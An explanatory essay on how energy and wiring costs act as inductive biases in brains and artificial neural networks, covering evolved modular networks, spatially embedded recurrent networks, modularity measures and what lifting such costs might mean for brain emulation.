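# Physical constraints as inductive biases in brains and artificial networks

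## The physical costs of a brain and how artificial networks are made to pay them

A brain consists of living cells, so every connection between two neurons takes up space and uses energy, and every electrical pulse a neuron sends uses energy too. An artificial neural network is a mathematical object that runs on a computer, and it is not subject to these constraints unless a programmer adds them. Researchers have added them, either while training networks or while evolving them in simulation. Many of the resulting networks resemble the cortex (the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain) in their wiring or in what their units respond to.

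It is less clear what the resemblance means. The physical constraints may only make a brain use fewer resources, or they may also steer it toward solutions that carry over well to new situations, perhaps even toward the particular ways in which people generalize. Whether they do matters to anyone who hopes to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, because the computer would not need to limit the brain's wiring or pulses.

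### What a brain spends

A neuron signals by sending a brief pulse, called a spike, down a thin fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, where the spike releases chemicals that let charged atoms flow into the receiving cell. Pumps in the membrane then have to push those atoms back out, which takes most of the energy used in signalling.

The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. In early childhood its share can reach half. Grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies, the synapses and the local wiring, uses about 70% of its energy for signalling. Synaptic transmission alone takes 49%, and spikes only 9%. Another 20% keeps neurons at their resting voltage, which they need to be ready to fire.

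Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that a single spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the compound that cells use as fuel. Roughly half of that energy supports the currents that the spike sets off in receiving neurons, and a third carries the pulse along the axon. Dividing the cortex's fuel supply by the energy per spike, Lennie found that the average neuron can sustain 0.16 spikes per second, or one every six seconds. Neurons in a monkey performing a task can fire up to 100 times a second for short stretches, so most of the others must be close to silent. If ten spikes in 200 milliseconds count as a strong signal, the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to signal strongly at a time. The calculation scales up measurements from rats and depends on several uncertain quantities, but even when Lennie adjusted all of them to lower the energy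 per spike, the sustainable average rate stayed below one spike per second.

A brain on such an energy budget benefits from a sparse code, in which few neurons are active at any one time. Spreading a few spikes over many neurons is most efficient if a spike uses much more energy than keeping a neuron alive and idle, but if idle neurons account for most of the energy use, it is better to have fewer neurons that fire more often. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) puts the most efficient share of active neurons between 1% and 16%.

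Wiring takes up space as well as energy. One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand, contains four kilometres of axon and more than 524 million synapses among some 200,000 cells, according to the US National Institutes of Health announcement *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025). Laughlin and Sejnowski report that axons and dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs) fill about 60% of the volume of grey matter. The long-range axons of the white matter occupy 44% of the volume of the human cortex. Thinner axons would save space but carry signals more slowly. Nearby neurons are more likely to be connected, which limits the amount of wiring needed. Two neurons in the same one-millimetre column of cortex have about a one in a hundred chance of a direct connection, compared with about one in a million for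 two distant neurons.

The brain uses most of this energy even at rest, and Jamadar and colleagues estimate that a demanding task adds only about 5%. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025) concludes that natural selection has probably acted more strongly on how brains are built than on how readily animals think. Experience still affects energy use to some extent. In *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) measured glucose inside the neurons of behaving mice and found that a task consumed less fuel after the animals had learned it.

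### Putting a cost into training

An artificial network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and passes the sum through a fixed function. To train the network, a programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss.

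Usually many settings of the weights fit the training examples equally well. Suppose a unit has two inputs, and in every training example the two inputs and the correct output are all equal. Any two weights that add up to 1, such as (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2), then give perfect answers. But the choice of weights matters when the inputs differ. If the first input is 0 and the second is 1, these three pairs of weights give outputs of 0, 0.5 and −2.

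An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit its data equally well. No learner can do without one. Even plain training has a bias here, since it shifts both weights by the same amount at each step and so preserves whatever difference the random starting values had. A physical cost supplies a less arbitrary one. The general recipe is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,C$$

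where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $C$ is the physical cost, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the cost counts. Machine-learning researchers call $\lambda C$ a penalty term or regularizer. In the two-input unit, let $C$ be the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ be small: training ends close to (0.5, 0.5). Now let $C$ be the size of each weight times the length of its connection, and place the second input farther away. Training drops the long connection and ends close to (1, 0).

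Neither cost depends on which input is reliable. If the distant input is the one that stays accurate outside the training examples, the length cost favors the wrong solution. A cost can therefore help or hurt generalization, meaning correct performance on cases not seen in training, and only a test on such cases can show which. Human-like generalization also requires the network to make the errors that people make.

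Wiring cost may count the connections, add up their strengths, or weight each by its length. Energy cost usually penalizes activity and synapses. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, for example, measures energy by expected synaptic strength, on the grounds that synaptic currents dominate a real neuron's energy use, and checks average firing rate separately. These measures are proxies, and nobody derives $\lambda$ from counts of ATP molecules, so experimenters have to try a range of values. At zero the cost has no effect, and when $\lambda$ is too large the optimal network has no connections.

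Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, say that no one knows which cost the brain minimizes, though they think it probably depends on firing rates and connection strengths. They argue that a few such details, combined with the demands of a task, narrow the possible solutions enough that networks arrive at brain-like ones. But they call this thesis "a long way from substantiated" and say that their evidence comes mostly from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, with much less from areas such as vision.

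### Limits, prices and rules that evolved under a price

A constraint on a network can be a hard limit or a penalty, and the difference affects what happens when someone removes it. A hard limit excludes some solutions, however useful they would be. For example, a firing rate cannot fall below zero, and Laughlin and Sejnowski report that axons have a minimum width of about 0.1 micrometres because random membrane noise becomes too great below it. Modellers build hard limits into a network, for instance by using units whose output can never be negative. A penalty, such as the term $\lambda C$, allows every solution but discourages some. Brains have long axons where those axons contribute enough to justify the resources they use.

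Some biological rules also evolved under pressure to save energy and now operate on their own. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of adult mice until they had lost 15% of their body weight. Neurons in the visual cortex then used 29% less ATP on excitatory synaptic currents while firing as often as before. Saving energy this way reduced precision. Each neuron responded to a 32% broader range of orientations, and the mice became worse at fine visual discrimination.

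The neurons were responding to a signal about the body's energy reserves, not to momentary hunger. The researchers let the mice eat their fill before each recording, and they could restore the lost precision by giving the animals leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases in proportion to its mass. A simulated mouse brain that included this response and received a low leptin signal would presumably still save energy, and see less sharply, even on a computer with power to spare.

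### Measuring modular wiring

Much of the research on wiring costs asks whether they produce modular wiring, in which connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. The usual measure is Q. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share one would expect if the same units, each keeping its number of links, had connected at random:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

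Here $m$ is the number of links in the whole network, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of link ends attached to units in that group.

Take two triangles with a single link between them. The network has seven links and so fourteen link ends. Put each triangle in its own group. Each group then contains three links and seven link ends, which gives

$$Q = 2\left(\frac{3}{7} - \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.36$$

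A worse split gives a lower Q. Moving one of the units on the joining link into the other triangle's group reduces Q to 0.12, and putting all six units in one group reduces it to 0. Researchers therefore use a program to search for the split with the highest Q and report that value.

A network can have a high Q without having modules in any ordinary sense. For example, if twelve units form a ring, each linked only to its two neighbours, dividing the ring into four arcs of three units gives a Q of 0.42, which is higher than the Q of the two triangles. A value of Q is therefore informative only when compared with the Q of networks that have the same number of units and links but were trained or evolved without the cost.

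### Emulation, and the argument about lifting the costs

An emulation is a simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) also requires the model to produce that behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, at a chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would fail because it could imitate the writer's style but would most likely invent an answer about a childhood memory that the diary left out. Human emulation remains far off. As of September 2025, researchers had complete wiring diagrams (connectomes) of adult fruit flies, but no method could record every spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain.

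The hardware for an emulation would have its own physical constraints, which differ from the brain's. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main bottlenecks in emulating a mammalian brain, and *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) points out that ordinary processors carry out every operation regardless of the strength of the synapse it represents, so a useless connection takes as much computation as a vital one. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) makes the broader point that the brain's energy limits come from having to build it out of cells and do not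 apply to other ways of computing. The operator of an emulation pays for electricity, but that expense affects the emulated neurons only if someone includes it in the rules that change their connections.

Would that be a loss? The case for thinking so rests on three premises.

1. Physical costs produced certain structure in brains, such as modular wiring and sparse codes.
2. That structure supports human-like generalization and human values.
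3. Lifting the costs would remove the structure.

If all three premises are true, an emulation without the brain's physical constraints would gradually come to generalize differently from the person it copied, and perhaps to care about different things. This worry resembles the evolutionary heuristic, which is to ask why a proposed improvement to an evolved system has not already evolved. But any one of the premises can be false even if the other two are true.

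Physical costs may have shaped the structure of brains less than the first premise assumes. *Network architectures supporting learnability* reports that the nematode worm's clusters of neurons sit in the arrangement that needs the least wire out of 40 million alternatives, but that the macaque's networks look more like layouts that shorten processing paths between regions than like layouts that save wire. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* examines the worm's connections rather than the placement of its clusters, and finds that neither wiring cost nor the ancestry of the cells is enough to explain their pattern. Computer models surveyed in *Annual Research Review* also fail to reproduce the full organization of brain networks from wiring cost alone. These findings don't refute the premise, because a network that only minimized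 cost would have no wires. They do mean that cost has to act together with the demands of a task, as it does in the recipe above, and that genes and development may account for some of the structure that appears to save wire.

A structure can also save resources without improving thought. The folds of the cortex shorten the wiring between neighbouring areas, but this does not mean that they improve inference. In the hungry mice, the code that used less energy was plainly worse. The second premise also combines two claims that need separate evidence, because a network might generalize as people do without sharing any of their values.

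An emulation starts from a finished brain, so if its connections never change, it keeps the original's structure even when the costs are removed. If its connections do change, the effect of removing the costs depends on what drives the change. Suppose the two-input unit is trained with the length cost until it settles near (1, 0), and the cost is then removed. Its answers are already almost perfect, so further training on the same examples barely moves the weights. The missing cost matters only when something else disturbs the weights, such as random drift or a new task, because nothing then pulls the unit back toward the short connection.

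## How a cost on connections produces modular networks

Natural selection can penalise wiring much as a penalty term does in training, because an animal that uses less energy on nerve fibres has more for everything else. In 1899 the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested that this saving might, as a side effect, divide nervous systems into modules.

Biologists later came to favour a different explanation, that modular organisms should be more evolvable. A mutation in one module leaves the others unchanged, so their descendants should adapt faster to new environments. But this benefit appears only over many generations, and selection for it may be too weak to explain how common modules are in nature. Saving wire, by contrast, helps an animal within its own lifetime. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether this immediate benefit is enough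 to produce modules.

### The eight-pixel retina

Each simulated network received a picture of eight black or white pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as an object, and the network had to indicate whether both sides contained one. Only 256 such pictures exist, so the researchers could test every network on all of them and score it by its share of correct answers. A network can solve the task by processing each side separately and then combining the results, but a network without this separation gets the same score if it gives the same answers.

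The pixels fed into three successive layers of at most 8, 4 and 2 hidden units (units between the input and the output), and then into a single output unit. A link could have a weight of −2, −1, 1 or 2, or be absent. A network had 129 adjustable numbers, including one threshold for each unit, so about $10^{90}$ different networks were possible.

Each run began with random networks, in a population of 1,000. In every generation the program compared networks in pairs, copied the winners and mutated the copies. A copy had a 20% chance of gaining a link and a 20% chance of losing one, and its weights and thresholds could shift by a step. Runs lasted 25,000 generations. In 50 runs only performance decided the winner, and in another 50 the cost of the connections counted too. That cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all the links:

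$$C = \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of unit $i$ on a plane, and the sum runs over every pair of linked units. The pixels and the output had fixed positions. Before calculating the cost, the program moved the hidden units to wherever they made $C$ smallest, because neurons in animals also seem to be placed where they need less wiring. The formula does not include the strength of a link, so a weak link adds as much to $C$ as a strong one of the same length.

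The program kept separate scores for cost and performance, whereas the recipe with $\lambda$ adds the cost to the performance score. It gave priority to performance by taking the cost into account in only one comparison out of four, on average. The results were much the same when it took the cost into account in every comparison.

After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. To test whether the modules matched the task, the researchers split each network into the two parts that gave the highest Q and checked whether the left and right pixels fell into different parts. The pixels were separated this way in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none without it. In 39% of the runs with the cost, and again in none without it, the network also contained one unit that gave the right answer for the left side and another that did so for the right.

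The networks penalized for their connections also performed better. The median one got every picture right, while the median network selected for performance alone got 98% right. A constraint cannot raise the best possible score, but it can make a good solution easier to find. Clune and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped here because it produced networks with fewer units and links, which left fewer parameters to optimize.

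### Why the cheapest networks are modular

The researchers then searched for the best network at every combination of cost and Q. They found networks that performed perfectly across the whole range, including some with high cost and low Q, so selection for performance alone need not produce modules. Below a cost of about 125, however, perfect networks with lower costs tended to be more modular. Selecting for lower connection cost moved populations into this region, and none ended up there without that pressure.

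A simplified network shows where the correlation comes from. Suppose one hidden unit recognizes the left object, another recognizes the right one, and both feed the output. This network needs only eight links from the pixels and two to the output, and its best split has a Q of about 0.40. If every pixel is also linked to the other detector, with weights too weak to change any answer, performance stays the same, but the number of links rises from 10 to 18 and Q falls to 0. Because the extra links don't affect performance, only selection for low cost removes these connections between the two sides.

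However, removing links tends to raise Q regardless of a network's task. Clune and colleagues found that even among random networks that performed no task, those with lower connection costs were more modular. The networks that evolved under the cost also had fewer links than the comparison networks, so some of the gap between 0.42 and 0.18 probably comes from sparseness alone. Another experiment also suggests that sparseness contributes. The researchers evolved networks to report whether any four pixels were black, a task that requires information from the whole retina and has no natural division. The cost still raised Q, though not as far as on the original task.

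The separation of the left and right pixels is therefore better evidence than Q, because sparseness alone would not make a network divide along the same line as its task. Geometry might produce that division, since the left pixels sit next to each other and a penalty on length favours linking neighbours. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the positions of the pixels at the start of each run. The median Q was 0.35, which did not differ significantly from the original result. Penalizing the number of links instead of their length also gave similar results.

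Two other controls ruled out side effects of the method. Replacing the cost with a random number, so that selection still used two scores, did not have the same effect. When mutations were ten times as likely to remove a link as to add one, but links had no cost, the networks kept about as many links as before and did not become modular. The main result also held for tasks built from several small logic problems. Networks evolved a separate module for each problem in nearly every run with the cost and almost never without it.

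### Adapting to a recombined task

To measure evolvability, Clune and colleagues took perfect networks evolved with and without the connection cost and changed their task from reporting whether both sides contained an object to reporting whether either side did. The objects stayed the same, so a network with a separate detector for each side only had to change how it combined their outputs. Networks evolved with the cost took a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for the others. When the task changed from "either" to "both", they took 12 generations, compared with 222.5.

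Each group kept its own selection criteria after the task changed, so the modular networks were still penalized for their connections as they adapted. The experiment therefore did not test whether they would have kept their advantage, or their modules, if the connection cost had been removed when the task changed.

Adapting quickly is also different from generalizing, because these networks went through further rounds of mutation and selection on the new task. The experiment could not test generalization, because selection used all 256 pictures and left none for a test. Very small networks have this limitation, but they let researchers check every answer and repeat the whole of evolution 50 times. That is enough to establish that a cost on connections can produce modules even when the environment never changes. The experiment cannot establish that brains became modular for this reason, particularly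 as the experimenters chose a task that divides neatly in two.

The main rival explanation is that modularity evolves in response to a changing environment. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon evolved networks on a similar retina task but repeatedly switched the goal between versions that shared the same sub-problems, a method they called modularly varying goals. Their networks became modular without any cost on connections, while networks with a fixed goal did not. Each switch favours lineages that can meet the new goal after a few mutations, and networks with a separate part for each sub-problem can do that. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a model simple enough to solve with equations, in which such switching produces modules and speeds up evolution.

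Bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks, which is some evidence for this account. But nobody knows how many environments change in a way that keeps the sub-problems the same, or whether they change often enough to produce modularity. Clune and colleagues found that a connection cost with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as goals that varied at the most effective rate, and more than goals that varied slowly. Combining the cost with varying goals produced the most. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and selection for evolvability may even depend on a connection cost. Such selection can act only once a population has enough modular structure to speed up its adaptation, and the cost could supply that first structure.

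Whether networks become modular also depends on how mutations change their connections. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that the usual rule in simulations, which adds a random number to a connection's strength, leads to sparse or modular networks only in special situations. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that, in simulated gene networks, sparseness and noise both strengthen the modularity that other mechanisms produce. Networks became more modular when they were selected for a second pattern of gene activity in addition to the first, and the increase was larger when their starting states were disturbed more often. Since networks can become modular for several reasons, a brain's modules alone are not enough to show that wiring costs produced them.

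### When networks learn instead of evolving

Two decades before the retina experiment, Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, trained networks with a penalty on large weights that was greater for longer connections. These networks tended to divide a task into subtasks, and their units communicated mainly with nearby units. The networks also developed features of topographic maps, in which neighbouring units respond to similar things.

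Clune and colleagues write that other researchers questioned how general this result was after it failed to replicate with other learning algorithms. They cite Bullinaria's *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (2001) for this. But Bullinaria's simulations tested whether networks would evolve modules simply because modules helped them learn, and did not penalize long connections.

Bullinaria trained networks to identify which of nine shapes appeared on a grid of 25 pixels and in which of nine positions. Simulated evolution set the learning rates and how many of the 18 hidden units served the "what" task, the "where" task or both. Populations trained with squared error evolved a separate group of hidden units for each task, while those trained with cross-entropy, another standard loss, evolved to share every hidden unit between the tasks and learned better.

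Bullinaria explains the difference in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*. Suppose an output $o$, which lies between 0 and 1, should equal $t$. Squared error changes the weights in proportion to $(t-o)\,o(1-o)$, and cross-entropy changes them in proportion to $(t-o)$. If the output is 0.01 when it should be 1, the correction is about a hundred times smaller under squared error than under cross-entropy. When two tasks share hidden units, learning one sometimes pushes the other's outputs to the wrong extreme, and a network trained with squared error recovers very slowly. Separate modules prevent this interference. A network trained with cross-entropy recovers quickly, so both tasks can benefit from using all the hidden units.

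In these simulations, then, modules compensated for a weak learning rule. When Bullinaria doubled the number of hidden units to 36, networks trained with squared error evolved modules with some random seeds but not others. Conclusions from a network with barely enough units for its task may not hold for a larger one.

A limit on connections gave a more reliable result. In the later study Bullinaria allowed only a fraction $f$ of the possible links between the hidden units and the outputs. Each task had nine outputs, so a unit that serves both tasks needs 18 links and a unit that serves one needs nine. If there are $N$ hidden units and $N_{\text{both}}$ of them serve both tasks, the fraction of links in use is

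$$f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{N_{\text{both}}}{2N}$$

With 72 hidden units, a limit of three quarters leaves room for 36 shared units, and a limit of one half leaves room for none. A network could keep more shared units by removing links at random, but the evolved networks didn't do this. Their number of shared units fell almost linearly as the limit $f$ dropped, reached zero at about one half and stayed at zero below that. Modules evolved below one half for every task and learning rule that Bullinaria tried, and the connections in real brains are far sparser than that.

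However, although modules made the best use of scarce links, the networks learned fastest when they had all their connections. Bullinaria expects that evolution would move toward full connectivity if that were physically possible. In the retina experiment, by contrast, the connection cost improved performance. The difference probably comes from the method of search. Random mutation finds good weights by trial and error, so every extra link makes the search harder, whereas a learning algorithm calculates how each weight should change and can use the extra links. If so, a learner with a good algorithm may lose little when the connection cost is removed. Bullinaria also found that extra connections help less as networks get larger, so a network the size of a brain might gain little from them either.

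### Modules made of smaller modules

Brains have modules inside modules, an arrangement called hierarchy. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) asked whether a cost on connections produces this as well. Their networks received eight binary digits and had to compute a logical function in three stages. The first stage gives 1 for each pair of digits that are both 1, and 0 otherwise, so the input 00 11 01 11 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. The second takes these results two at a time and gives 1 if exactly one of the two is 1, which produces 1, 1. The last gives 1 if both of these are 1, so the final answer here is 1. As with the retina, only the final answer counted toward the score.

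Across 30 runs of each kind, networks that evolved with the cost were more modular and hierarchical, and they contained units that solved more of the intermediate steps. Networks without the cost eventually performed about as well but tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer. When the researchers changed the problem, the networks with the cost again adapted faster. For example, a module that detects whether two digits differ needs only a little rewiring to detect whether they match.

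Modularity and hierarchy were strongly correlated (0.92), so one might have been a by-product of the other. To test this, Mengistu and colleagues evolved a third group of networks under the connection cost while also selecting against high modularity (Q). These networks were no more modular than those evolved without the cost, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the intermediate steps and adapted faster.

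Something other than a high Q must therefore have caused the faster adaptation, but it need not have been hierarchy. Networks that evolve under a connection cost have fewer connections, so evolution has less to adjust. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that this sparseness might explain some or even all of the benefit, and they did not separate its effect from those of modularity and hierarchy. The same doubt applies to the retina networks. This matters for an emulation because, if sparseness caused the benefit, a network could lose its modules and still adapt quickly, or keep its modules and lose the benefit as it gained connections.

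### Cheap wiring without modules

A network's connection cost can also fall sharply without the network becoming modular. Dehghani (2026), in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, studied reservoir networks, whose units feed back into one another through random connections. Training adjusts only the output weights. Dehghani evolved populations of 300 such networks to predict a chaotic system and selected them for accuracy only. Their average connection cost nevertheless fell from about 68 to about 29, while their average modularity (Q) stayed within 0.002 of zero.

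The networks had almost no modular structure at any point, with Q ranging from −0.028 to 0.036 across the population. Dehghani describes their modularity as stable and intermediate, about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that scale runs from the lowest Q in the population to the highest, so 0.44 corresponds to a Q of zero.

This does not contradict the retina experiment, because evolution could change different things in the two studies. Dehghani's algorithm could change five general settings, such as the number of units and the number of links per unit, and then drew the individual links at random. It could reduce the wiring everywhere but could not selectively remove the links between two potential modules. The task also had no obvious division into parts. In the retina experiment, mutations added and removed single links, and the task had two halves.

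Real nervous systems show from another direction that cheapness alone is not enough. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs*, took the positions of 276 neurons in the nematode worm and of 103 areas in the cortex of the macaque. They kept the positions and the number of links fixed and searched for the links that minimized

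$$J = \alpha W + (1-\alpha)P$$

where $W$ is the total length of wire, $P$ is the total number of steps on the shortest paths between all pairs of neurons or areas, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The search first rescaled both quantities to make them comparable.

When $\alpha$ was 1, only the amount of wire mattered, and the modeled worm network used just over 1% of the real worm's wire but lost its modules. Well over half of the neurons sit close together in the head, so nearly all the links ended up there, and the neurons of the body and tail formed little more than a chain. Putting a little weight on short paths brought the modules back. It created long connections from the head that held the network together, so the remaining links could form local groups along the body and in the tail. At the best setting, about 23% of the neurons still fell into a different module from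 the one they belong to in the real worm.

The macaque's areas already form two clusters in space, so the pressure to save wire was enough to produce modules there. It did not produce hubs, which are neurons or areas with far more links than most. Hubs let signals cross the network in few steps, but they need long connections. When path length counted heavily, the model created a single hub linked to every other area, usually the primary auditory cortex, which has only two links in the real data. When saving wire counted for more, with $\alpha$ around 0.9, several regional hubs appeared. They included an area that processes visual motion and a prefrontal area, which have the most links overall and the most outgoing links in the real macaque network. The model also often made hubs of two other areas that are not hubs in the real network.

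A network with several regional hubs also withstands damage better than one that depends on a single hub. Chen and colleagues found that both real networks have more long connections than their model predicts, which suggests that something besides short paths shapes brain wiring. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* proposes that this other factor is the need to turn sensation into movement. It divides the worm's neurons into six modules, and in seven of the fifteen possible pairs, the modules overlap so much along the body that a statistical test shows no significant difference in their positions. If saving wire were the main reason for the modules, each should occupy its own stretch of the worm.

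The same pattern appears in larger brains. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* compares the modules of the mouse and fruit fly brains with those of artificial networks that use as little wire as possible. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the artificial networks scored 0.68 for the mouse and 0.62 for the fly, while benchmark models scored 0.84 for both. The match was best for modules at the edges of the brain, such as the fly's optic lobe, and worst for central modules that intertwine with their neighbours, such as the mouse's hippocampal module.

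## What happens when units have positions and long connections cost more

In the retina experiment, signals ran one way from the pixels to the output, and evolution found the connections by trial and error. Much of the cortex consists of loops, and its connections change as animals learn. *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a wiring cost to a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another so that an input can still influence activity many steps later. Every unit had a fixed position in space, and an ordinary learning algorithm trained the connections to solve a task while keeping long ones weak. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's announcement, *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023),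 describes the network as a model of "a very simplified version of the brain".

### Building the cost in three steps

The same group reused the design in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024). A hundred units fill a box five units wide, five deep and four high. Any unit can connect to any other. Every unit receives the input and feeds the output, so the task does not favour any part of the box.

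The task requires memory. For 20 time steps, the network receives a goal in one of the four corners of a three-by-three grid. The goal then disappears for 10 steps. For the last 20 steps, the network receives two options and has to pick the one closer to the remembered goal. Guessing is correct 25% of the time.

The training loss follows the usual recipe, $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda C$. The simplest version of $C$ adds up the sizes of the weights between the units:

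$$C_1 = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

This is a standard regularizer, known as L1, and it pushes many weights to zero wherever the units sit. The next version multiplies each weight by $r_{ij}$, the distance between the two units:

$$C_2 = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, r_{ij}$$

If neighbours in the box are one step apart, opposite corners are about 6.4 steps apart, so a connection between corners costs 6.4 times as much as an equally strong one between neighbours. The full version adds a third factor, $k_{ij}$, called communicability:

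$$C_3 = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, r_{ij}\, k_{ij}$$

Communicability measures how easily a signal can spread from one unit to another along every possible route. The calculation first rescales the weights so that no single large weight dominates. It then counts the direct link in full, two-step routes at a half, three-step routes at a sixth, and longer routes at less and less. Multiplying a connection's penalty by its communicability raises the penalty where signals already pass easily between the two units, so it is highest for strong, long connections that duplicate existing routes.

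Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with $C_3$ and 1,000 with $C_1$, over a range of values of $\lambda$. The retina experiment left open how much of its effect came from sparseness alone. The plain weight penalty $C_1$ also makes networks sparse, so a difference between these two groups is more likely to come from the factors that $C_3$ adds.

### What changed in the wiring and in the units

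Both groups solved the task equally well, but the spatial networks were more modular. The paper's preprint reports a Cohen's d of 1.07 for modularity (Q), which means that the two averages were 1.07 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of the same width, a randomly picked spatial network would be more modular than a randomly picked comparison network about 78% of the time. The spatial networks were also closer to small-world networks, which combine tightly clustered neighbours with short paths between any two units. That difference was smaller, with a d of 0.59, so under the same assumption the spatial network would be closer to a small-world network in about 66% of pairs.

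The units' responses changed too, although the networks were not penalised for activity. In the spatial networks, units that carried information about the goal tended to sit near one another. The researchers also measured how much each unit's activity depended on the goal and how much on the options. If every unit responded to only one of these, the two measures would be negatively correlated across units. The median correlation was −0.30 in the comparison networks and −0.06 in the spatial ones. We would expect a value near zero from a mixed code, in which single neurons respond to several variables at once. The comparison networks were also far from −1, so the difference is one of degree. A penalty on activity can favour the opposite kind of code, in which each unit responds to a single variable.

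The spatial networks were also less active on average, so a wiring penalty can reduce the energy used for signalling, at least in this model.

The two kinds of network were equally accurate, so the brain-like features neither harmed nor visibly helped performance on this task. The task is easy enough for both kinds to do well. Sheeran and colleagues, for instance, report recurrent networks that got more than 90% of the answers right. On a harder task, either kind might do better than the other.

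### A middle range of penalty strength

Modular and small-world wiring, mixed codes, low activity and good accuracy occurred together only in a middle range of $\lambda$.

Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025) found a similar range with different networks and tasks in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*. They placed 131 recurrent units at random points on a circle and allowed fewer than 10% of the possible connections between them. The cost was weight times distance, as in $C_2$. During training, they repeatedly removed connections and added the same number elsewhere, favoring short ones. The networks learned to recognize handwritten digits, phases of hand gestures, and human activities such as walking and falling.

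For the activity task, the researchers varied the strength of the wiring penalty from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$. As it increased, accuracy could rise at first, then stayed level and finally fell. Q and the clustering of connections both rose considerably, peaked near where accuracy was best, and then declined. Across all three tasks, networks with a suitable wiring penalty were more accurate on test data than networks without one. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because the penalty works like ordinary weight penalties, which make a network less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. They also suggest that fixed positions leave fewer equivalent solutions to search through.

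Too strong a penalty can make a network less modular because, when the number of connections is fixed, the network can reduce the penalty further only by shrinking its weights or making the remaining connections even shorter. Chen and colleagues' model of the nematode worm similarly lost its modules when only wire length counted.

The same study compared its networks with the nervous systems of the nematode (279 neurons and 2,194 links) and the larva of a sea squirt, *Ciona intestinalis* (177 neurons and 1,920 links). Each artificial network had the same number of units as the animal, in the same positions, and the same number of links, but training determined which units those links joined. The study compared connection lengths using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This takes the share of links shorter than a given length in the network and in the animal, and finds the largest gap between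 the two shares at any length. The gap was large when the penalty was weak, shrank as the penalty increased, and grew again when it became too strong. At intermediate penalties, the networks matched the animals' wiring lengths fairly closely and still performed well.

This comparison matters because the models don't show where a real brain lies on the scale. Experimenters find the middle range by trying many settings and looking for those where brain-like features appear together. An animal can't do this, and the burden of its wiring depends on its cells and food supply. The match with the worm and the sea squirt suggests that at least two small animals have evolved to be in something like the middle range. This evidence is limited because two networks can have the same mix of short and long connections but link entirely different neurons.

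### How much of the modularity is geometry

Like the ring of twelve units, the box can have a high Q without any real modules. If each of its 100 units is linked only to its immediate neighbours, the resulting grid has 235 links and no natural boundaries. Yet dividing it into eight blocks keeps 170 of the links within blocks and gives a Q of almost 0.6. A penalty that only shortened connections could therefore raise Q regardless of the network's task.

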